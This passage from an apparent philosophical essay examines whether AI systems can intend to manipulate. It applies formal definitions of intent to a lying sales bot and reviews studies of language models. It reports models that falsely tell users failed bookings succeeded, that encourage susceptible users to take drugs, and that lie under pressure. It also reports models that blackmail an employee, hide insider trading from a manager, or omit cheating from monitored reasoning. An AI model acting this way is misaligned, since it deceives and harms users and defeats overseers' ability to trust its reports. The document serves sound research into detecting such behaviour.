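To state the test exactly, we need a list of acts, a causal model that describes how some facts depend on others, and the probabilities the agent gives to the situations it might be in. We also need a utility function, which is a number for how good each complete result is for the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, meaning the average over possible situations, weighted by their probability. Let *a* be the act it chose, *O* an outcome, and REF(*a*) a "reference set" of other acts to compare with *a*. The agent does *a* in order to affect *O* if

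Σₛ Pr(*s*) · *u*(*s*, *a*) ≤ max over *b* in REF(*a*) of Σₛ Pr(*s*) · *u*(*s*, *b*, with *O* as under *a*)

The variable *s* ranges over the possible situations, Pr(*s*) is the probability of each, and *u* is utility. The left side is the expected utility of the chosen act. The right side is the expected utility the best alternative would have if *O* turned out exactly as *a* would have made it.

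The simple test considers one outcome at a time, so it can fail when an agent has more than one sufficient reason to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If either death were certain anyway, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other, so the simple test implies that he intends neither. The full definition therefore allows us to treat a set of outcomes as certain, provided that no smaller set would change the agent's decision. If both deaths were certain, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends both.

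A formal test for intent also has to identify which result the agent intended. If a surgeon operates on a man who will otherwise die of lung cancer, and the operation kills him, she meant to affect whether he lived but didn't intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the intended result as the best one the agent thought possible, though they concede that when that result is unlikely, it is more natural to say the agent hoped for it.

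### A sales bot

Suppose a shop's chat bot earns 10 for every coat it sells. A plain description of the coat sells it with probability 0.2, so a plain message is worth 2. The bot can instead write that only two coats are left, although the warehouse is full. The customer believes this with probability 0.8. She buys with probability 0.5 if she believes it, and with probability 0.1 if she doesn't, because an obvious trick puts her off. The false message also leads to complaints, at an expected cost of 0.5. Its total value is

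10 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) − 0.5 = 3.7

so the bot sends it.

Now suppose that a rumour would make customers think coats were scarce just as often, whatever the bot wrote. The plain message would then be worth

10 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 4.4

This is more than 3.7, so the bot would switch, which means it sent the false message in order to produce the belief. If the complaints were certain instead, the plain message would be worth only 1.5 and the bot wouldn't switch, so the complaints were a side effect.

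| What we hold fixed | False message | Plain message | Would the bot switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7 | 2.0 | No |
| The belief, as often as the false message causes it | 3.7 | 4.4 | Yes |
| The sale, as often as the false message causes it | 3.7 | 4.2 | Yes |
| The complaints | 3.7 | 1.5 | No |

The figure of 4.4 applies if customers complain about the message and not about the belief. If the belief caused the complaints, the plain message would be worth 3.9, and the bot would still switch.

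The bot intends the customer to think coats are scarce. It doesn't need her belief to be false, since a real shortage would sell just as many coats. Most human liars would likewise be happy for their stories to be true. So if manipulation requires an intention that the target form a false belief, the manipulator must aim to produce the belief and think it false, but she need not aim for it to be false. To meet that requirement, the bot would need some estimate of the warehouse's stock as well as an aim.

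### Changing the alternatives

The result of the test can change with the alternatives we compare, even if the bot does the same thing. Suppose customers can buy only through a link in the bot's message, and we compare the false message only with sending nothing. Even if every customer already thought coats were scarce, sending nothing would sell none, so the bot wouldn't switch to it. On this comparison, the bot intends the sale but not the belief that coats are scarce.

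Or suppose the bot knows a second lie, that the price will go up at midnight, which is also worth 3.7. If the reference set includes this lie, the bot has an alternative as good as the first lie before we fix any outcomes. The smallest set of outcomes we must fix to make some alternative good enough is then the empty set, so the definition implies that the bot intended nothing. The same would be true of a con man with two equally good lies.

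Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the reference set, the alternatives an act is compared with, because including every alternative can give strange results. They imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. He took the job both to earn the money and to impress her if it is compared with not working, but only to impress her if it is compared with the other job.

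Both answers seem right, because people explain a choice differently depending on what they contrast it with. But the argument that machines don't manipulate is about whether a machine has the required intention, not whether it has one relative to a list of alternatives. Its defenders and critics would first have to agree on the list. For the sales bot, the natural alternative to include is what an honest seller would have written, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a reference set may include the morally right act.

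The result also depends on numbers that may never have been observed. The calculation assumes that a customer who thinks coats are scarce buys with probability 0.5 even after a plain message. If that probability were below about 0.41, the bot would no longer switch, and the belief would no longer count as intended. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, objects that the definition requires utilities even for situations that make no sense, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded. The definition also requires a known utility function and an agent that maximises it. Carroll and colleagues observe that a language model's representation of the world is usually implicit and hard to access.

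### Intending an outcome in a particular case

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the basic idea but apply it to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Their example is a recommender that earns a reward whenever a user watches. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the recommender, though it cannot cause this. Because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is based on the best possible result, it implies that the recommender intends people to "watch" only when they are asleep.

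Ward and colleagues avoid this by fixing an outcome only in the circumstances where fixing it makes a difference. They prove that, on their definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision is a cause of that outcome. Suppose one of the bot's customers had already read about a coat shortage and would have believed in it whatever the bot wrote. The bot didn't intentionally cause her belief, but it did intentionally cause the belief of another customer who learned of the supposed shortage from its message. The definition also requires only one suitable alternative, so the bot still counts as intending the belief when a second lie would have worked equally well.

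Their recommender can show users either what they like or addictive material that everyone watches. If it shows the addictive material, it intends them to watch, because it would have no reason to prefer that material if they were going to watch anyway. But by the same reasoning, a recommender that shows people what they like also intends them to watch. So the intention to keep someone watching can't be what makes the addictive recommender manipulative. That intention would supply only the first of Baron's two components.

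The test so far requires us to know what the agent believes and wants. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which we change the environment so that the outcome is certain and see whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always finds the best policy, however we change the environment, and departs from its original policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best.

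The behavioural version can show that an agent's success in training was misleading. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs through a level to collect a coin, normally at the far right. Researchers trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent kept running to the end, so on this test it hadn't intended to get the coin. The test did find that intention in an agent trained with coins in many places, because it changed course when the coin was moved.

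### Ambulances, bananas and explosives

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. In a version where the user also said that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 told him to chew an aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to seek medical help.

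They also gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user suggested a banana, but kept hinting if he suggested an apple. In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 treated "monkey" as a means to "banana", writing that it had to get him to say "monkey" first and moving on to "banana" once he had.

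But the test gave an awkward result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when his request mentioned that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case the test is wrong. Or it may have understood them all along, and the name may have shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm. In that case it may really have intended to teach him.

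Adding a sentence to a prompt can change the reply for many reasons, and it doesn't make anything certain. Even a model that only imitated typical medical advice would probably write something different to a patient with an ambulance on the way. The banana conversations are better evidence because they include a control, in which mentioning a different fruit didn't stop the hints. Still, these demonstrations use only a handful of conversations, so they don't show how reliably GPT-4 behaved this way.

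### Foreseen but unwanted results

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from criminal law instead of philosophy or psychology because the counterfactual definitions of intent conflict with the law in some cases. For example, a man plants a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, and would do so whether or not the passengers were going to die. The counterfactual definitions all imply that he doesn't intend their deaths, but a court is unlikely to excuse him for that reason.

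On this account, an agent *directly* intends a result if it had alternatives, could tell whether the result occurred, foresaw that its act could cause the result, and aimed at it. The result need not occur or even be likely. An assassin who takes a shot that will probably miss still intends to hit his target, and someone who plants a dud in the belief that it is a bomb intends it to explode. An agent also directly intends any necessary step towards what it intends, so someone who sets off a bomb to collect insurance money directly intends the explosion.

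The passengers' deaths fall under *oblique* intent, which covers side effects that the agent regards as almost certain. It corresponds roughly to "knowledge" in the Model Penal Code, so it involves foresight but no aim. In Ashton's formal version, an agent that does *a* to bring about *y* obliquely intends a separate result *x* if either

Pr(*x* given *a*) > *C* or Pr(*x* given *a* and *y*) > *C*

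where *C* is a threshold that we choose, presumably close to 1. The second condition is for unreliable bombs. If the bomb has a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, the passengers will probably live. But they will certainly die if the plan works, and that is enough.

The bot aims only to make the customer believe its message, but if its records show a full warehouse, it can be almost certain that this belief would be false. It then directly intends the belief and obliquely intends its falsity, as most human liars do.

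Whether the bot obliquely intends to cause complaints is less straightforward, because it depends on whether we consider a single message or all the messages sent in a day. Suppose one false message in ten leads to a complaint, and each complaint carries a penalty of 5. A complaint from any particular customer is then unlikely. But if the bot sends fifty such messages in a day, and customers complain independently of each other, the chance of at least one complaint is about 99.5 per cent. Ashton makes a similar point about recklessness, that an automated system can repeat a small risk until harm is very likely.

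Ashton's account of direct intent is too broad in what it accepts as showing that an agent aimed at a result. It is enough that the agent had an alternative it expected to be less likely to cause that result. Ashton defends this as what courts do, since they can't observe anyone's thoughts. Someone who fires a loaded gun at a person's head can hardly claim that he meant no harm. Having such an alternative is often good evidence of an aim, but using it as the definition turns side effects into aims. The plane's owner could have gone shopping instead, which would have been less likely to kill the passengers, so he would directly intend their deaths, and few cases would be left for oblique intent to cover. Carroll and colleagues, in their summary of Ashton's definition, require instead that the result benefit the system, which would exclude both the deaths and the complaints.

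Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, recommend that regulators use these conditions, and they define deception by an AI system as intentional in the same sense. The system must create a false impression of its own goals, capabilities, workings or effects, aiming to distort the user's understanding, preferences or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Because the false impression must be about the system itself, the definition fits a bot that pretends to be an impartial adviser better than one that lies about coats.

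### Thermostats and seat-belt alarms

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold, but not if we keep the room at 20 degrees by other means. Its behaviour changes when the outcome is certain, so it seems to intend the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition may apply to a very broad range of systems, but they say it becomes more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent.

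A stricter reading would exclude the thermostat. Formally, the system's policy has to change, meaning its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The thermostat's rule stays the same when the temperature reading changes. But during a conversation, GPT-4 also follows a fixed rule for producing replies from text, and the sentence about the ambulance changed only the text. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well "agent" and "policy" fit language models. For their demonstrations, they treat any difference in the meaning of a reply as a change of policy. It is hard to justify applying this looser standard to GPT-4 but not to the thermostat.

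The more important difference is how widely a system can adapt. If an electrician wires the heating backwards, so that turning it on cools the room, the thermostat will keep cooling a cold room. A person would notice and turn it off. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition by Kenton and co-authors on which an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If customers stop falling for false claims that coats are scarce, a sales bot that keeps learning from its results will stop making them, while a bot with a fixed script will continue. On this definition, only the learning bot is an agent, even if both bots send the same message today.

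The distinction also matters when a device influences a person. Some cars sound an alarm until the driver fastens her seat belt, much as a teenager might nag for a phone. If stopping once the belt is fastened were enough to count as having an aim, the alarm would meet half of Baron's definition of a manipulator. But it would make the same noise even if drivers found it soothing and left their belts off, so it isn't an agent in Kenton's sense. It is more natural to say that the car's designers are nagging the driver.

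### Is this the intention philosophers meant?

Ward and colleagues try to define the intention *with which* someone acts, such as writing in order to finish a paper. They distinguish this from intending to do something in the future and from the way mental states are about things. The first sense seems to be the right one for manipulation. Margaret mentions the quiet house to get Tom home, and she would talk about something else if he were coming anyway. Like Bratman's theory, the test separates her aim from what she merely foresees.

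The formal definition of intention from Ward and colleagues captures less of Bratman's idea of commitment. They argue that choosing a policy commits an agent to its later actions. But their definition covers a single decision, and choosing a policy once isn't the same as keeping to it when new considerations come up. This gap may not matter much for manipulation, since people can manipulate on impulse.

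Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss Davidson's climber, who loosens his grip out of nerves. On their account, an agent intends an act only if it could have done something else. The climber had no alternative when he let go, so he didn't intend to let go. This seems right, but the modeller has to decide what he could have done. Similarly, they say that whether a man with a gun to his head intends what he does depends on whether we list refusing and dying among his options.

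Searle could accept every calculation about the sales bot and still deny that the word "coat" means anything to it. The formal definitions don't answer him, because they describe how the bot's choices depend on what customers believe, not whether the bot understands what a belief is. They do make it harder to deny that existing programs have intentions on the grounds that nobody can say what such an intention would be. Someone who thinks manipulation requires more than functional intent can now compare that requirement with a fairly definite account of functional intent.

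Engineers may also be able to remove functional intent while leaving much of the influence in place. Carroll and colleagues describe proposals to train a system on a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which its outputs have no effect on certain parts of a user's state, such as her preferences. If the model assumes that videos don't affect her moods, the system can't select one in order to frighten her. This is a gain, because it removes a reason for the system to learn to frighten people. But the system may still show her a frightening video for some other reason, and she will be just as frightened.

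## What experiments show about intent in language models

To apply the formal tests, we have to see how a system behaves when an outcome is already certain. But experiments on manipulation by language models usually measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people change their minds.

### A goal from the experimenters

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the matter with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side.

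In the explicit condition, these instructions also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the non-explicit condition, they didn't mention the tactics and told the model not to deceive participants or invent false information. After at least five exchanges, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

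Another language model checked Gemini's messages in the policy studies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of messages in the explicit condition and 8.8 per cent in the non-explicit condition.

The effects on participants didn't follow the same pattern. The table gives rounded percentages calculated from the published figures. Its first three rows include only people who initially leaned the other way.

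| What participants did | Cards | Non-explicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed which fund they preferred | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed which supplement they preferred | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Spent their bonus on a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

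On policy and finance, the model changed more minds than the cards, but instructing it to use manipulative tactics made no clear difference to how many people changed sides. On health, only the model with those instructions did better than the cards. The differences in donations and supplement purchases were small enough to be due to chance.

Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in the direction the model was arguing for. The appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them when people were already resisting.

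Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as *deliberately* bypassing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. But they measure tactics and effects, neither of which shows that the model did anything deliberately. The model they use to check for tactics can detect an appeal to guilt, for example, from the words alone. Its accuracy was about 95 per cent on clear cases labelled by experts, but only 57 per cent on a harder set labelled by laypeople.

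The experimenters treat the non-explicit condition as a measure of Gemini's "more intrinsic propensity" to manipulate. But even in that condition, they gave the model a goal and hid it from the participants. The study therefore can't show whether Gemini would try to change anyone's mind without being given such a goal.

Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations in which a language model played the participant. The tactics appeared in 22.3 per cent of messages in the non-explicit condition, but in only 1.9 per cent when the instructions were simply to help the participant decide. So the tactics depend on the goal, which we would expect if the model used them in order to persuade, but also if it was writing the way campaigners do, since leaflets against facial recognition cameras are full of frightening predictions. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether the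 frightening predictions stop once the participant agrees.

### Learning whom to encourage

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports manipulative behaviour that the researchers produced without asking for it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers trained the model towards replies with very good ratings and away from those with very bad ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

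In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

In another setting, users confided in the model as if it were a therapist, for instance about a temptation to take drugs. Williams and colleagues made just 2 per cent of users susceptible, meaning they rated the model well when it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage the susceptible users and give the rest sensible advice, even when the descriptions of the susceptible users didn't call them gullible.

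The prompts contained no request for this behavior. Before the training, the model had almost always behaved well outside one setting, in which users asked whether to try something risky. So neither its instructions nor the human writing it had learned from earlier can explain the change, though both may have supplied some of the material.

The encouragement meets the explanatory condition, since the model gives it partly because it worked on similar users. It is less clear that the model encourages a man to take drugs *in order to* please him. Training might have produced that aim, or only a habit of encouraging anyone who sounds dependent, just as getting biscuits in the past made the toddler's crying a reflex. The conversations in the therapy setting lasted a single reply, so the model never had to try another approach after its first one failed.

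Williams and colleagues also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this could stop the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all. This change of tactics is weaker evidence of an aim than it would be in a salesman, because the training process selected the new tactic, as competition selected the sweets beside the supermarket tills. No single version of the model had to look for another way to achieve a goal.

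Targeting of a few susceptible users is easy to miss if we look only at a model's average behaviour. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The study's main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues argue that running the experiment on real users would be costly and might be unethical. The study shows that training on ratings can produce targeting, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

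More recent experiments have also given the model a goal. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 invented scenarios, using a hidden prompt to give each model its main objective. GPT-4o played the user, and a version of the same model scored the conversations for fifteen manipulative strategies. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower than those four, although it ranked above three of them on a general measure of ability, so more capable models don't always manipulate more.

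The scoring model also read a "thought" that each model wrote before every reply, as a clue to its strategic intentions. But a thought that mentions a hidden objective may show only that the model has read its hidden prompt. Yue and colleagues also found that the tactics of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, changed a great deal with both harmful and benign instructions, which makes it harder to treat its score as a measure of a settled inclination to manipulate.

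In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had a model with a harmful hidden objective give advice to 488 people. Some used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics and the incentives behind them. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the objective than the other participants' did, and they thought the model less well-intentioned. This is evidence about when people attribute bad intentions to a machine, but it doesn't show whether the machine has any.

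### Contradicting its own answers

The phone-bill agent can't intend to make the clerk believe something it takes to be false unless it takes things to be true or false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it otherwise seems to take to be true.

To test whether a model will lie about, for example, whether the American poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020, Ren and colleagues first give it a prompt that pressures it to say something false, such as a request for a press statement in which the truth would be inconvenient. Then they ask it about the poverty rate three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions to check that its answers are consistent. If they are, the researchers count the neutral answer as the model's belief, and count the statement it made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that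 belief. If the model was wrong both under pressure and when asked neutrally, they count the statement as a mistake rather than a lie.

Among ten well-known models of early 2025, the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power answered the neutral questions more accurately, but they weren't more honest under pressure. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation of these results.

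The definition of lying that Ren and colleagues adopt also requires the speaker to intend that somebody believe the false statement. They say that this intention is "built into the fabric of the examples", and they don't test for it separately. A press statement is meant to be believed, but that intention may belong to the imaginary company rather than the model. Even a human ghostwriter might draft the statement without caring whether anyone believed it.

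Some of the benchmark's prompts also nearly tell the model to lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of prompt, including requests to spread misinformation and to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that complies contradicts its own answers, but it may just be doing what the user asked or matching the draft's style.

Ren and colleagues give some further evidence that the benchmark detects lying. After GPT-4o had replied, they tried to take it out of its assigned role and asked whether what it had said was true. In the clear cases, its answer agreed with their verdict 83.6 per cent of the time. But GPT-4o could have answered by comparing the statement with what it would normally say, without any access to its reason for making the statement. We could test this by inserting a false statement written by another model and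 seeing whether GPT-4o also admits that it is false.

They also asked models to choose between imaginary outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet or hiding a fault in a product from a client. Models with a stronger preference for the honest outcomes lied less often in the benchmark. This suggests that the lies depend partly on something fairly stable in each model, not only on the wording of the prompt.

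Researchers have also looked for signs of dishonesty inside models. As a language model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Ren and colleagues gave a model the same inputs with instructions to be honest and then dishonest, and subtracted one set of activations from the other to find an "honest" direction. They then trained the model to shift its activations in that direction. This improved honesty scores by 6.6 and 13.1 per cent in two small models. Just adding a request for honesty to the prompt improved them by 12.2 and 8.8 per cent.

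Changing the activations changes what the model says, so the difference in activations isn't just a by-product. But the difference came from comparing two instructions, so it may only reflect whether someone has told the model to lie. An intention to deceive would have to concern what the other person comes to believe, and this comparison doesn't isolate such an intention.

*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers study misbehaviour in AI models, points out that even similar set-ups for detecting deception have led to inconsistent conclusions. It is often unclear what the model believed or how it understood the situation. This is a serious problem for settling the question of intent by examining a model's internals. To build a deception detector, researchers need examples they already know are deceptive, and if deceiving requires an intention, they must first have some other way of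 recognising one.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes that reasoning seems to reveal an intention to deceive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a model managed a share portfolio and received an insider tip. When later explaining a trade to its manager, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't admit to using the tip and would give a different account. If a human trader had written this in his diary, few people would doubt that he meant to deceive the manager.

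However, other experiments suggest that such reasoning can leave out what really influenced an answer. In some that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers gave models multiple-choice questions along with a hint, for example by hiding the answer in the data attached to the question. The hint often led a model to change its answer, but its reasoning mentioned relying on the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. (A later passage in the same paper gives this as the share that *failed* to mention the hint, apparently by mistake.)

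Williams and colleagues found something similar when they let a trained version of their therapy model reason in private. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as best for the user, even if it had to misread the user's situation to do so. It also quite often proposed deceiving users for their own good, and very occasionally gave an openly harmful motive. The model had written no such reasoning during training, so the researchers hadn't trained it to reason this way. They compare the result to motivated reasoning in people, and are reluctant to conclude much from it about intent.

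Much of this reasoning, taken at face value, would excuse the model under Noggle's 1996 account, which also excuses the mother who sincerely thinks her son belongs at home. But concern for the users doesn't explain why the model encouraged only the susceptible ones. Those users had rewarded encouragement and the others hadn't, and this difference is missing from the model's reasoning. The omission doesn't show that the model had no aim, because Joan might say just as sincerely that she simply loves giving presents.

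So if a motive is missing from a model's reasoning, we can't conclude that it played no part. A motive that does appear is more useful evidence if it affects what the model does, which is possible because a model can draw on its earlier text as it writes its answer. Suppose the phone-bill agent writes "clerks are kind to widows, so say her husband has died" and then sends the clerk that story. We could test the line's influence by deleting it and letting the agent continue from that point. If the agent no longer told the story, the line was part of what guided it, even if it was a very incomplete account of the agent's reasons. If the agent told the story anyway, the line may not have influenced it.

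Developers can also unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Summerfield and colleagues mention a study in which researchers monitored models' reasoning for signs of cheating, and the models seem to have learned to leave those signs out. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad motive, the model may stop writing it down but continue the behaviour.

### Apes and leading questions

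In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists thought they had taught apes to use language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", observers thought she had invented a phrase. Then Herb Terrace, who had hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed video recordings of Nim's sessions, counted his signs, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him to make the right ones. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was just a repeated request for an orange.

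Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at the UK AI Security Institute, think that research on "scheming" by AI models risks the same mistakes. By scheming they mean the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want a model to have. They criticize the research for missing control conditions, unclear theories, exaggerated interpretations and overreliance on anecdotes. They think the evidence is too weak to show whether or not models can scheme.

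One example is a well-known story in which GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on GPT-4's behalf. The full prompts aren't public, so we can't tell whether they also encouraged GPT-4 to lie.

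In another experiment, a model acting as an office assistant blackmailed an employee after learning from an email that he was having an affair. The researchers acknowledged that their scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment shows that the model can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in an ordinary office.

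Summerfield and colleagues also object to descriptions that assume an intention. In one study, a model wrote favourable comments about a car company's research because its instructions told it to. When an auditor later asked about unethical requests, it didn't mention this one. The researchers called this "spontaneous deception", but the model may not have classed the request as unethical. Elsewhere, Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether a result depends on the frightening story used in the experiment. If a model wavers between conflicting instructions, researchers could check whether it also wavers when choosing between two desserts.

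The complaint about anecdotes applies much less to the larger studies of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues compared thousands of conversations with a control group, Williams and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, and Ren and colleagues compared each model's statements with its own neutral answers. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that more researchers are using controls and reporting statistics. *Position* extends their critique to the technical methods rather than trying to rebut it.

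The complaint about leading prompts is more difficult. For scheming, it matters a great deal whether a model would pursue a harmful goal that nobody gave it, so a goal supplied by the experimenters undermines the result. But a manipulator doesn't need to have thought of the goal herself. If a manager tells a salesman to frighten pensioners into buying burglar alarms, and the salesman does it, he intends to frighten them even though the aim came from his manager.

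Role play is similar, at least when the role guides what someone does to a real person. Imitation is a stronger objection to the claim that a model intends to manipulate. If a model produces frightening sentences only because they are common in sales talk, and would produce them regardless of their effect, it doesn't produce them to frighten anyone.

The table shows which of these rival explanations each study leaves open as an account of the model's behaviour.

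| Study | Following instructions | Playing a part | Imitating human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, non-explicit condition | Open for the goal, but the prompt didn't ask for the tactics | Open | Open |
| Williams and colleagues | Excluded as the cause of the change | Excluded as the cause of the change | Not enough by itself, because later training changed the behaviour |
| Yue and colleagues | Open | Open | Open |
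| Smith and colleagues | Open for the goal | Open | Open |
| Ren and colleagues | Open, especially where the prompt requests a falsehood | Open | Open, though the design excludes most simple mistakes |

Williams and colleagues rule out the most alternative explanations, but their model may still have only learned a habit. We could test this with a user who sounds just as dependent as the others but mentions that she is always grateful when someone talks her out of taking drugs. If the model was trying to please her, it should now warn her against them. If it encouraged her anyway, that would suggest a habit, more like the thermostat that keeps cooling a cold room after the electrician wired it backwards.

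## Who manipulates if the machine cannot

If manipulation requires intention and the propaganda feed has none, the feed cannot manipulate its viewers. Those who watched in disgust may still feel that somebody did something to them. Anyone who accepts the argument has to explain who did it, or what happened if it wasn't manipulation.

### The people behind the feed

The obvious answer is that the company manipulated its users and the feed was its tool. Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, defend this kind of answer for websites and apps that firms design to make money. They compare these to billboards, which don't need intentions of their own because the advertiser has them. They also insist that manipulation requires intention, since otherwise accidental influences, such as a contagious yawn, would count.

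Nys and Engelen think the companies' intentions are easy to find. They quote Google's advice to app developers: "To maximize your revenue, consider multiple monetization models for your app." Graff objects that the advice doesn't show what kind of influence Google intends. He is right, since a developer could follow it by charging a monthly fee and removing all advertisements.

But Nys and Engelen also cite Facebook's founding president, who said the company set out to take as much of people's time and attention as possible by "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology". His statement describes the method as well as the goal, so Graff's objection doesn't apply to it. A company that chose its design for that reason would probably be a manipulator even on Noggle's strict 1996 account. The company behind the propaganda feed is different because, as far as we know, nobody there set out to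 exploit anything.

Graff doubts that we can usually find the intention that manipulation requires in the company, its employees or the algorithm. Most philosophers who have analysed group intentions trace them to the intentions of individuals. We could instead attribute an intention to a company whenever that helps to explain its decisions and statements, much as Dennett would. But companies control their statements carefully, so those statements are poor evidence. The motives we can safely infer, such as a wish to make money, are too general to count as an intention to manipulate.

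This is mainly a problem with public statements, and internal documents can reveal more. Graff describes one, obtained by *The Australian* in 2017, according to which Facebook could tell from teenagers' online activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements. The document is therefore evidence of Facebook's abilities but not its intentions. A memo proposing to sell diet products to the anxious teenagers would have been evidence of intention.

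Each person at the company may have a good excuse. Suppose one team chose viewing time as the measure of success without knowing what people were uploading. Another team reviewed the uploads and knew about the propaganda, but didn't know how the program ranked videos. Neither team could have predicted the result, although anyone who knew both facts could have. Graff quotes Van de Poel and Royakkers on cases like this, where an organisation can foresee a harm that none of its members could. Since people can't intend what they couldn't have foreseen, no individual here is a manipulator.

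Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt reach a similar conclusion about systems that maximise engagement. They think this kind of manipulation is emergent, meaning that it resembles collective action and doesn't originate in any individual's intentions, according to Jongepier and Klenk's summary in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. If this is still manipulation, either a group can intend what none of its members intends, or manipulation doesn't require intention.

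Graff sets the algorithm aside because the claim that algorithms have intentions is so controversial that critics of social media would be unwise to rest their case on it. This is sensible advice for campaigners, but it isn't evidence that algorithms have no intentions.

The company might still count as a manipulator under Baron's two requirements, since it wanted people to watch and click, and perhaps cared too little about what would make them do so. But it is comparable to a manager who pays his salesmen a bonus for every burglar alarm they sell and never asks about their methods. One salesman finds that frightening pensioners works, and he manipulates them. The manager is also at fault, but it is less natural to say that he manipulated the pensioners, because he had no idea what the salesman would tell them.

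A defender could reply that the salesman is another person, whereas the feed is only a tool, so the company is responsible for whatever it does. If a man leaves his lawnmower running and it wakes the neighbours, he has woken them. But this is true because people can wake each other by accident. If manipulation requires intention, the company must also have intended the tool's effect to count as manipulating anyone.

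However, the company's claim that nobody intended the result is most plausible on the day a feed launches and gets weaker with time. Suppose its staff read a report showing that propaganda keeps people on the site, and leave the program alone because revenue is up. Like Jane when she decides to leave the mud on her cheek, they didn't plan the effect but are taking advantage of it. The claim stays plausible for longer if nobody reads the reports, which gives a company that wants to avoid the charge of manipulation a reason not to read them.

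### Speaking loosely

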